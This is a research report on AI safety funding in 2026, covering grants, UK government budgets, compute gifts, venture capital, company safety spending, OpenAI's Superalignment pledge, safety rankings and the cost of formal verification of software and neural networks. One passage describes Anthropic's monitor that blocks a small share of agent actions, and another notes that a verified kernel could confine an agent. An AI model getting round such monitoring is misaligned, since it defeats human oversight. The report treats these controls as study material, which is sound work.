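Many safety grants pay for training, policy work, events or publicity. Such spending may reduce risk, but calling it research would be misleading. By November BlueDot had given $5.7 million to 95 people who wanted to move into AI safety or biosecurity, and $3.5 million in 1,181 rapid grants to small projects. A Silicon Valley non-profit close to the safety movement plans to spend $10 million on journalism about AI (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*).

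A single grant often pays for several kinds of work. FAR.AI planned to use its new funding to grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers, start a governance team, train at least 20 fellows a year and hold more workshops. Its announcement did not break down the funding by activity.

Headcount gives a rough way to divide the $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Technical researchers made up about 55% of the people in the field growth analysis described earlier, so if money followed people, about $1 billion would go to technical research. The true share may be higher because technical work needs costly computing power. But some technical organisations also run courses and events, and some policy work is also research, including studies of AI's economic effects.

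### Government budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests powerful models before release and researches their risks. DSIT, the government department responsible for it, planned a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The department describes this as enough to maintain current operations, although a flat budget buys less each year as prices rise.

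In October 2026, the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted this to $161 million. The government did not specify what period the money would cover. Spread over four years, it would raise the annual budget to £90 million, or about $121 million at the same exchange rate. If the institute received it all in one year, that year's budget would be £180 million, or about $240 million.

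DSIT places the whole institute under research and development, so the budget does not separate research from testing and administration. Two programmes clearly fund outside research. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes the first, a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects. The second is the Alignment Project, which has more than £27 million for research on making AI systems follow human intentions. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, so only part of the money is public. Together, the two programmes equal about half of one year's budget, and grantees will probably spend the money over several years. Most of AISI's budget therefore seems to pay for its own staff and testing.

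Canada contributes to the same project. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects under the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, each with $165,000 for one year and a possible second year, for a first-year total of $660,000. The £27 million pool may already include Canada's money, so adding the two without checking could count it twice.

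In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the NSF jointly run AI Forge, which pays universities to study how to interpret, control and test AI systems. Each award is worth about $1.5 million for one year. A full world total would also include what the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Singapore spend on safety research or testing.

General research budgets are harder to use. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has £220 million for 2026/27, rising to £400 million in 2029/30, but that covers all its many programmes, including the one on mathematically verified AI. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, has set aside £1.6 billion for AI over four years, or £400 million a year. If safety received 3% of that, matching its share of AI research articles in ETO's broad count, it would get £12 million a year. UKRI has made AI that can explain its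 decisions a priority, so the actual share could easily be two or three times as large, but the amount would still be smaller than AISI's budget.

The rest of the UK's October package shows why a heading such as "AI security" is a poor guide to research spending. It includes £165 million for defences against biological threats, £60 million for using AI in cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in the country's infrastructure. This is mitigation spending, of which research is only a part, and much of the money will pay for using AI. A further £10 million a year is for studying AI's effects on jobs, which is part of the 2015 research agenda, under economics.

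### Computing power as a gift

In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing power for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Researchers will get $50 million worth a year for five years through Nvidia's partner cloud companies, according to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026). Recipients include Imperial College London and a new laboratory that Imperial, Oxford and University College London founded together.

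Adding even the annual $50 million to the grants would be a mistake, because a laboratory can pay a researcher with a grant but not with computing time. Suppose a team would have bought $100,000 of computing this year and instead receives $500,000 worth for free. It saves $100,000, which it can spend on anything. The other $400,000 worth lets it run experiments it would not have paid for, so that computing is probably worth less to the team than its price. Providing computing also usually costs the giver less than the price.

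OpenAI and Anthropic will give the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for their models. Thinking Machines Lab offers safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). If the companies also include these credits in their own safety budgets, adding outside funding to company spending will count them twice.

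Some projects lack computing power, and a team with enough staff but too few chips might prefer Nvidia's gift to a smaller sum in cash. The gifts should therefore have their own line, showing their annual value and noting that the valuation is the giver's.

### Venture capital

Investors also fund companies that sell AI security and testing. The available figures come from New Market Pitch, a firm that sells reports on this market and has an interest in making it look large. Its *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* counts about $369 million from 20 deals in 2024 and $626 million from 25 deals in 2025. The average deal grew from $18 million to $25 million while the median fell from $18 million to $9 million, so a few large deals account for the increase.

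New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* reports that companies raised $817 million between January 2025 and March 2026. The firm defines safety commercially, so the total covers attack testing, filters for chatbots, governance software and security platforms. Five companies raised more than half of it.

Some of this money makes AI systems safer, but it differs from a grant. An investor buys a share of a company and hopes to sell it for more. The company may spend the money on salespeople, advertising and offices as well as research, and it has good reason to keep useful findings from its competitors. It will also concentrate on problems that customers pay to solve, such as leaks of company data, which leaves out many of the severe risks that concern philanthropic funders.

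Some funders invest as well as give grants, so the same money can be counted more than once. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, Coefficient Giving buys shares in AI and biosecurity companies and by default donates them to a charity that distributes mosquito nets. If it invested $10 million in an AI security company, that money could be counted as venture capital, as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI and, once the shares were donated, as the malaria charity's income.

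### Three totals for 2026

The table gives three totals for grants and public budgets, excluding gifts in kind and venture capital. The fourth column is based on the assumption that technical research receives 55% of the money.

| Total | What it includes | Amount | Technical research | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Coefficient Giving's published and announced grants, SFF's main round, and AISI's original £60 million | $0.67 billion | $0.37 billion | 79% |
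| Middle | Awards from 2025 and 2026, each spent over two years, plus AISI with its extra £120 million spread over four years | $1.23 billion | $0.68 billion | 57% |
| High | Every forecast in the list of funders, plus AISI with all its extra money in one year | $2.09 billion | $1.15 billion | 48% |

The middle total leaves out the four funders that may pass on other people's money, and reduces the OpenAI Foundation's forecast to the $130 million it said it was finalising. The low total is based on a strict standard of evidence, but it is not a minimum for the year's spending, because it counts multi-year grants in full and excludes those from earlier years. The high total measures what funders have promised. The middle total is the most suitable for comparison with the risks of a single year, though its two-year assumption is only a guess.

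All three totals are somewhat low for the world because AISI is the only public body they include. They would still be in the same range if the other governments together spent twice as much as the UK. Adding all of Nvidia's gift and the 2025 venture capital to the high total would be a much larger error, because it would raise that total to nearly $3 billion, more than twice the middle estimate.

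Coefficient Giving's share of the listed philanthropic funding should fall from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, mainly because other funders are growing. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, over $200 million of its giving that year, across all causes, came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. But counting by organisation makes the field look less dependent on Moskovitz than it is, because he also provided $29 million of SFF's 2026 round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons.

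The newer money also depends heavily on the price of AI companies' shares. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. That forecast covers all charitable causes, but if 1% of the new money went to AI safety, the field would receive an additional $400 million a year.

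Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to such a fall too. One commenter put the chance at 10% or more. Another suggested that the loss might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. That is reassuring only if the companies lose value because technical progress has slowed. Investors could instead lose confidence in the companies' profits while the systems kept improving, which would reduce safety funding but not the risk.

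AI safety research suddenly lost a major funder in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. The FTX Future Fund, which was financed by FTX, had given roughly $32 million to AI safety between February and August of that year. After the bankruptcy the fund closed, and many recipients had to return grants from the preceding three months.

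## What AI companies spend on safety

AI companies probably account for a large part of all spending on safety research. They control most of the compute needed for experiments on the most capable models, and only they can change how those models are trained. Counts of grants and public budgets leave out this spending, which is the hardest part of the total to measure.

Safety spending is hard to measure partly because the same work often has several purposes. Suppose an engineer who costs a company $1 million a year trains a chatbot to refuse requests for malware. The work reduces misuse, but it also makes the chatbot easier to sell to banks and better at following instructions. The company could reasonably record the safety cost as $1 million, a third of that, or nothing. Computing costs are just as hard to divide, because the same chips may run a safety experiment one day and train a product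 the next.

Monitoring AI agents is another borderline case, because running a monitor is mitigation rather than research, though researchers can learn from what it catches. Anthropic uses one to check agents' actions on its own systems before they take them. In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that the monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff review the 50 or so most urgent. A company might pay for such systems even if it didn't care about severe risks, because they can also stop an agent from deleting its files.

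### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic made its finances public on 26 October 2026 by filing a Form S-1, which a company must file in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. That duty does not set a minimum for safety spending.

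Press reports on the S-1 and its amendments give no figures for safety staff, safety compute or safety costs, but they do show the size of the budget that any safety spending comes from. The table combines figures from *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026).

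| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Nearly $10 billion |

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that total operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion, so compute made up more than half. That compute was used to answer customers' requests as well as for research. Rijo reports that $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute came from short-term deals, which cost much more than long-term contracts for similar capacity. If a company ran its safety experiments on the more expensive capacity, its safety spending would rise without any increase in research.

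The third-quarter accounts also include a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. That is more than all the funders on Manifund's list expected to give to AI safety in 2026. Some of the donations may eventually pay for safety research, but the charge covers gifts to any eligible cause, so it should not count as company safety spending.

In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) criticize Anthropic for not disclosing how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it compute and also distribute its models. They expect the company's IPO filing to set a precedent for other AI companies that go public. If it does, investors may learn a lot about those companies' revenue and compute, while safety spending is still reported only as part of larger items.

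### Comparing companies

Epoch AI publishes the most useful comparisons, though they cover compute and general spending rather than safety. *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) reproduces Epoch AI's estimates that compute made up between 57% and 70% of total spending in 2025 at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The estimate for Anthropic was $6.8 billion out of $9.7 billion. The remainder is hard to interpret because Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses, according to its *company spending breakdown*.

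These proportions make headcount a poor guide to cost. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. One per cent of that is $500 million. If OpenAI has about 200 safety staff, as Bloomberg's column suggested, and each costs $1 million a year, the team costs $200 million a year. Shifting one per cent of compute to safety could therefore add more to safety spending than doubling the team.

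For some companies, outsiders do not know how much compute goes to frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had computing power equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The range is wide because Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. Meta's figure is uncertain for a similar reason. Any estimate of Google DeepMind's safety spending as a percentage of its compute would therefore use a total that could be wrong by a factor of two.

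### Anthropic's figure for safety compute

Anthropic has published one direct measurement, an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports. Research driven by AI used about 12%, some of which may also have been safety research, so the two shares can't be added together. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that frontier developers could report how much AI research AI itself carries out, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute.

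A single week is a small sample, and the share can change even if safety work does not. If safety experiments use 6 of 100 units of compute and the company then starts a training run that uses another 50, safety's share falls from 6% to 4%. Anthropic also decided for itself what to count as safety, the point on which definitions differ most.

The 6% may also understate the effort. According to IT之家, Anthropic says safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. Studying a model's internal workings or designing a test can take a researcher months but use relatively few chips. A company might therefore assign 20% of its researchers to safety but only 6% of its research compute.

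Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company, where they would have access to internal data and monitor measures such as these. The safety share would be much more informative if the evaluators recorded it every month under a fixed definition. Comparing companies would require the others to adopt the same definition.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's Superalignment pledge shows why the wording of such a figure matters. In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, the company announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years.

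The words "to date" limited the pledge to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many people remember it as 20% of all the company's compute. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, according to You's estimate. If its compute grew at that rate from 2023, the pledged amount would equal 6.7% of the total after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full and still have been devoting less than 1% of its compute to the problem by 2026.

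The pledge also set no schedule. OpenAI could have provided 20 units every year, 5 units a year for four years, or very little until the final year, so the team could not easily show that the company was behind.

In May 2024 *Fortune* reported that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The *Fortune* report relied on anonymous sources familiar with the team, but Leike's statement supports its main point. OpenAI published no figures showing how much the team received.

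Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI closed the team less than a year after announcing it and moved the remaining members to other research groups. The company then set up a board-level Safety and Security Committee to oversee safety decisions about new models. It also has an internal Safety Advisory Group, but company leaders can override the group's recommendations. These bodies may influence which models the company releases, but neither replaces a commitment to give researchers a known amount of compute.

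### The proposal for one third

In the same month that OpenAI closed the team, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 colleagues published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) in *Science*. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. This target uses the broad sense of safety research and adds ethics, so the gap between it and Anthropic's 6% does not directly measure how far the company falls short.

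Bengio and colleagues argued that capability research was moving far ahead of safety research. Companies were racing to build systems that could act on their own, but nobody knew how to make such systems reliably honest, understand their reasoning or detect every dangerous ability. The researchers expected some of these problems to need new scientific ideas, which take time, and they worried that companies would cut corners because other people would bear much of the harm. They described spending a third of the AI research budget on safety as comparable to what companies spend on capability, but if the rest went to capability research, safety would receive half as much.

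Anthropic's compute costs illustrate what different shares would mean. They were $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about $29 billion. The reported figures do not separate research from serving customers, so half, or $14.5 billion, is assumed to be for research. The right-hand column compares each result with $0.68 billion, the middle estimate of what grants and public budgets provide for technical safety research in 2026.

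| Share for safety | Safety compute in 2026 | Multiple of outside funding |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.7 billion | 1.1 |
| 6% (Anthropic's July estimate) | $0.9 billion | 1.3 |
| 20% | $2.9 billion | 4.3 |
| 33% | $4.8 billion | 7.0 |

If only a quarter of the compute were for research, every amount would halve. The amounts also leave out researchers' pay. Even so, one company's safety compute may be worth about as much as all the technical research that outside funders pay for, so a total that excludes companies could easily miss more than half of the money. But company and outside funding buy different things. A university group needs its grant mainly for salaries, while Anthropic's funding provides compute for questions that Anthropic chooses.

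Spending a fixed share of the research budget on safety is easy to explain, and safety research would grow along with capability research. The main weakness is that safety spending would follow the budget rather than the risk. A company that found a cheaper way to train dangerous models could cut its research budget and its safety spending together, just as the danger increased.

A 33% target would also reward companies for relabelling existing work. A developer could reach it by counting instruction-following, content moderation and customer security as safety, without starting any new projects. An auditor would need a definition precise enough to prevent this.

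A rapid increase would also be hard to spend well. Going from 6% to 33% in the example would add about $3.9 billion of compute a year, or $6.5 million for each of the roughly 600 full-time technical safety researchers counted worldwide in 2025. That count misses many academics, but a company would still struggle to find enough good experiments at once. A target that rose over several years, or that counted researchers as well as chips, would be easier to meet without waste. Some proposals would make a minimum share of compute a legal requirement.

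### Grades for conduct

Because spending is hard to see, people sometimes use safety rankings as a substitute. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition came out in July. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in each area from A to F, each deciding how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

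| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Existential safety | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | No |
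| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Companies with better practices may be more willing to describe them, but answering also gives the reviewers more evidence, and taking part is one of the indicators. The other four may therefore have received low grades partly because they did not answer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models for others to adapt, since customers can add their own safety controls.

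None of the index's 37 indicators measures spending. Two cover research, one a company's own technical work and the other its support for outside researchers, and the rest cover matters such as whistleblowing, watermarks and military use. A company could therefore improve its grade at little cost by publishing a policy it already follows, while another could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on research and still get a poor grade because its leaders can overrule the safety staff. Although the index cannot replace spending figures, it is useful for judging whether a company is likely to act on what its researchers find.

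The summer index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now say they would pause only if competitors did too. Keeping such a pledge could cost far more than a research programme. Anthropic's revenue is $17 billion a quarter, or about $5.7 billion a month, so delaying a model expected to bring in a tenth of that would cost about $570 million a month. This would be mitigation spending, which counts of research grants or safety staff would not include.

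The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) sees the same pattern in Anthropic's filing. He concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does. Companies write prospectuses to attract investors and limit legal risk, so the filing's tone is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in an emergency. But investors who buy shares on the basis of the filing may object if the company later gives up a lot of revenue for safety.

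### The White House deadlines

Some of this information may soon reach outside auditors. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

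The requirement could make the most difference at SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already have safety teams, so they may need to do little more than hire an auditor. The agreement does not cover Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral.

Neither deadline alone would reveal what the companies spend. A safety team would count whether it had five people or 500. An auditor of internal controls normally checks whether a company follows its own procedures, such as testing a model before release, which doesn't require knowing what the tests cost. Auditors may also report only to the company or the government. The January standards could change this by requiring each company to report its safety staff, the compute they used and the total cost, all under one definition of safety research.

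## What formal verification can prove, and at what cost

Funding for formal verification pays for proofs, whose value depends on what they prove. Researchers try to prove that ordinary software is correct, that a neural network has a particular property, or that a whole AI system will be safe in the world. They have succeeded with some important pieces of ordinary software and with fairly small neural networks, but nobody has proved that a general-purpose AI system is safe in the world.

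### Ordinary software

The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel controls which programs can use a computer's memory and devices, so a bug in it can undermine the security of everything on the machine. In 2009 researchers published a proof that seL4's C code always behaves as its specification describes.

The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, of which the team verified 7,500, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it. People wrote the proof by hand, and a computer checked it. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for every verified line of code. Designing, documenting, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years.

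About 12 of the 25 person-years went into the proof of the kernel itself, and most of the rest went into tools and proof libraries that later projects could reuse. Even counting only those 12 person-years, a program of one million lines would need about 1,600 person-years if effort grew only in proportion to length.

Verified components such as the seL4 kernel have since held up against testers who made sustained attempts to hack real systems built with them, including a manned helicopter. Ammann recounts these tests in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme.

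However, the proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. These assumptions are part of φ in the theorem, and an attacker who finds a fault in the processor may be able to get around the proof. The seL4 project therefore still tests the kernel, partly to cover code that the proof assumes is correct. Researchers can sometimes replace an assumption with another proof, as with CompCert, a C compiler that has its own proof of correctness. By early 2011 testers had spent about six years of processor time on CompCert without finding a case where it produced wrong code.

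This kind of verification is useful for AI safety because AI systems run on ordinary software. A verified kernel could stop an AI agent from accessing certain files, and the proof would hold however the agent reasoned. The proof would not show that the agent made good use of the files it was allowed to open.

### Bounds for a small neural network

A neural network is harder to verify because nobody wrote its rules down. Training produces a large collection of numbers, and no line of code corresponds to "stop at a red light". Researchers instead choose a set of inputs and try to prove something about the output for all of them. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the task as showing that no input in the chosen set leads to an unsafe output.

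For an image classifier, the inputs might be all pictures that differ only slightly from a photo of a stop sign, and the unsafe outputs all answers that name a different sign. Testing cannot rule out an unsafe output, because there are far too many such pictures to try. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns against the common mistake of concluding that a model is robust because an attack on it failed.

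A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is enough to show how a proof works:

*h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)*

*h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)*

*y = h₂ − h₁*

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the network is safe whenever y is above zero. The simplest way to prove it is safe is to calculate the lowest and highest values each quantity could take, called its interval bounds. The table shows these bounds for a narrow and a wide range of inputs.

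| Quantity | Both inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 | Both inputs between 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| h₁ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| h₂ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| y = h₂ − h₁ | 0.1 to 0.7 | −0.3 to 0.9 |

For the narrow range, y is at least 0.1, so the network is safe for all of the infinitely many inputs in it. For the wide range, the bounds show only that y ≥ −0.3, which does not prove that the network is safe. It is safe there too, since the true minimum is 0.1. The −0.3 comes from subtracting the highest h₁ from the lowest h₂. These two values cannot occur together, because h₁ is highest when x₁ is 0.7 and h₂ is lowest when x₁ is 0.3. Interval bounds do not account for h₁ and h₂ depending on the same inputs.

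A verifier can recover the proof by splitting the problem according to the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂. Substituting gives y = (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1 because x₂ is at least 0.3.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ = 0. That leaves y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is also at least 0.1.

Splitting alone would not have been enough. When x₁ ≥ x₂, plain intervals still give −0.3, so the verifier must also track the formula that links y to the inputs. The best current tools combine such formulas with splitting.

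The example needed only one split because only one ReLU had an input that could be either positive or negative. Each additional ReLU like this can double the number of cases, so ten can produce 1,024 cases and 30 more than a billion. Good tools rule out many cases early, but the problem is NP-hard, and no known method is fast for every network. For large networks, researchers therefore mostly use methods that never certify a false property but sometimes fail to certify a true one, as happened with the wide range.

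### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare their verification tools every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

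Each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for proving the property or finding a valid counterexample, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers grouped related tasks into benchmarks and allowed at most six hours for each. The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on seven of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Time limit per task | Solved |
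|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance for aircraft) | 13,000 | The advice to turn follows set rules | 116 seconds | 100% |
| safeNLP (sorting sentences) | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its category | 20 seconds | 100% |
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | Slight changes to an image do not change its label | 100 seconds | 62% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | As for ViT | 480 seconds | 80% |
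| CIFAR-100 (image labels) | 2.5–3.8 million | As for ViT | 100 seconds | 80% |
| TinyImageNet (image labels) | 3.6 million | As for ViT | 100 seconds | 89% |
| VGGNet-16 (image labels) | 138 million | Changing some or all pixels slightly does not change the label | 20 minutes or less on average | 100% |

Across the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 94%. Almost a third of the tasks came from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny, and without them the share falls to 91%. The safeNLP proofs cover only the small network that classifies lists of 30 numbers, not the separate language model that turns each sentence into such a list.

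The solved total consists of 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, so "solved" does not always mean that the network was safe. On the traffic sign networks, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 tasks, and no tool proved any property. A counterexample can still be valuable to an engineer, who learns exactly which image causes the failure before a car encounters it on the road.

The results do not get steadily worse as networks grow, because each benchmark's designers decide how hard its tasks are. VGGNet-16 had only 18 tasks, some of which changed just one pixel. The designers of the ViT benchmark removed tasks that a basic method could easily verify. Transformers are also harder to verify because their calculations are more complicated, and the designers had to shrink the ones they used to make the problem manageable. This is discouraging because today's language models are also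 transformers.

One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 ViT tasks. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed this benchmark, cautions that it may not expose tools that certify false properties, because the team removed most tasks with a known counterexample. ACT received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth overall, received 94. Verifiers have bugs, like other software, and the organisers would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

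A correct proof may also not hold for the network when it runs. Many proofs are based on exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so an output proven to be just within the limit can fall outside it in practice.

### Why language models are out of reach

VGGNet-16 was the largest network in the competition. Leading developers do not publish the size of their best models, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about one trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16.

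*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies related methods to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. It tests whether slight changes to the numbers that represent a text could alter the next token (a word or part of a word) that the model predicts. For one size of change, the method certified 54% of 50 samples with a safety factor of 1.5 and 40% with a factor of 2. The researchers preferred 2 because it gave no wrong results in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is useful evidence, but not a proof, because the factor could still fail in a case they didn't check.

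A proof about one short text and its close neighbours would still leave out nearly everything that users might type. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. A verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers would have to try all of them in the worst case, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains. Researchers can avoid this by limiting the proof to prompts with a regular structure, such as a form with a few fields to fill in, but most people do not use chatbots that way.

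Verification also requires a formal definition of the unsafe outputs, which faster computers would not provide. For an aircraft, engineers can turn "do not turn towards a plane that is close on the left" into a few inequalities. Nobody knows how to write a formula that identifies every answer that would help someone build a weapon, because whether an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows and plans to do.

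### AI has made proofs cheaper

Writing proofs by hand made seL4 so expensive, but the cost of writing proofs has since fallen sharply. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes every step of an argument in a formal language, and a computer checks it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of AI agents wrote a complete proof of the theorem in 11 days in 2026, a job mathematicians had expected to take years. The proof has 13 million lines, 65 times as many as seL4's, and the only human guidance was occasional high-level instructions from one researcher.

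Smaller proofs no longer require a large company's resources. In another experiment, researchers at Anthropic used agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions. In three days, the agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

Anthropic's agents produced about six billion tokens of output for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which would cost $150,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million. That excludes the text the agents read and their earlier failed attempts. The seL4 kernel took 25 person-years, which would cost $5 million at an assumed $200,000 per person-year. The projects are too different for a close comparison, and the seL4 figure includes designing and writing the kernel. Even so, a funder who rejected a verification project as too expensive a few years ago has good reason to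 ask for a new estimate.

The agents' early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the researchers moved them to a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which others. Verifying a large program would probably need similar infrastructure, and funding it may do more good than funding another proof.

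*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025) tested whether language models could write code together with a proof that it met a formal specification. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, and the models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. The sets differ in size and content, so the gaps do not show how much harder each language is. The models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

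AI has also helped to build verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP 2026, is "vibe-coded", meaning AI wrote code for it from instructions in ordinary language. It solved 3,108 tasks in the main track, only 56 fewer than the winner, and received no penalties. However, nobody had proved Vibecheck itself correct, so the evidence for its reliability comes from testing.

### A cheaper proof of the wrong thing

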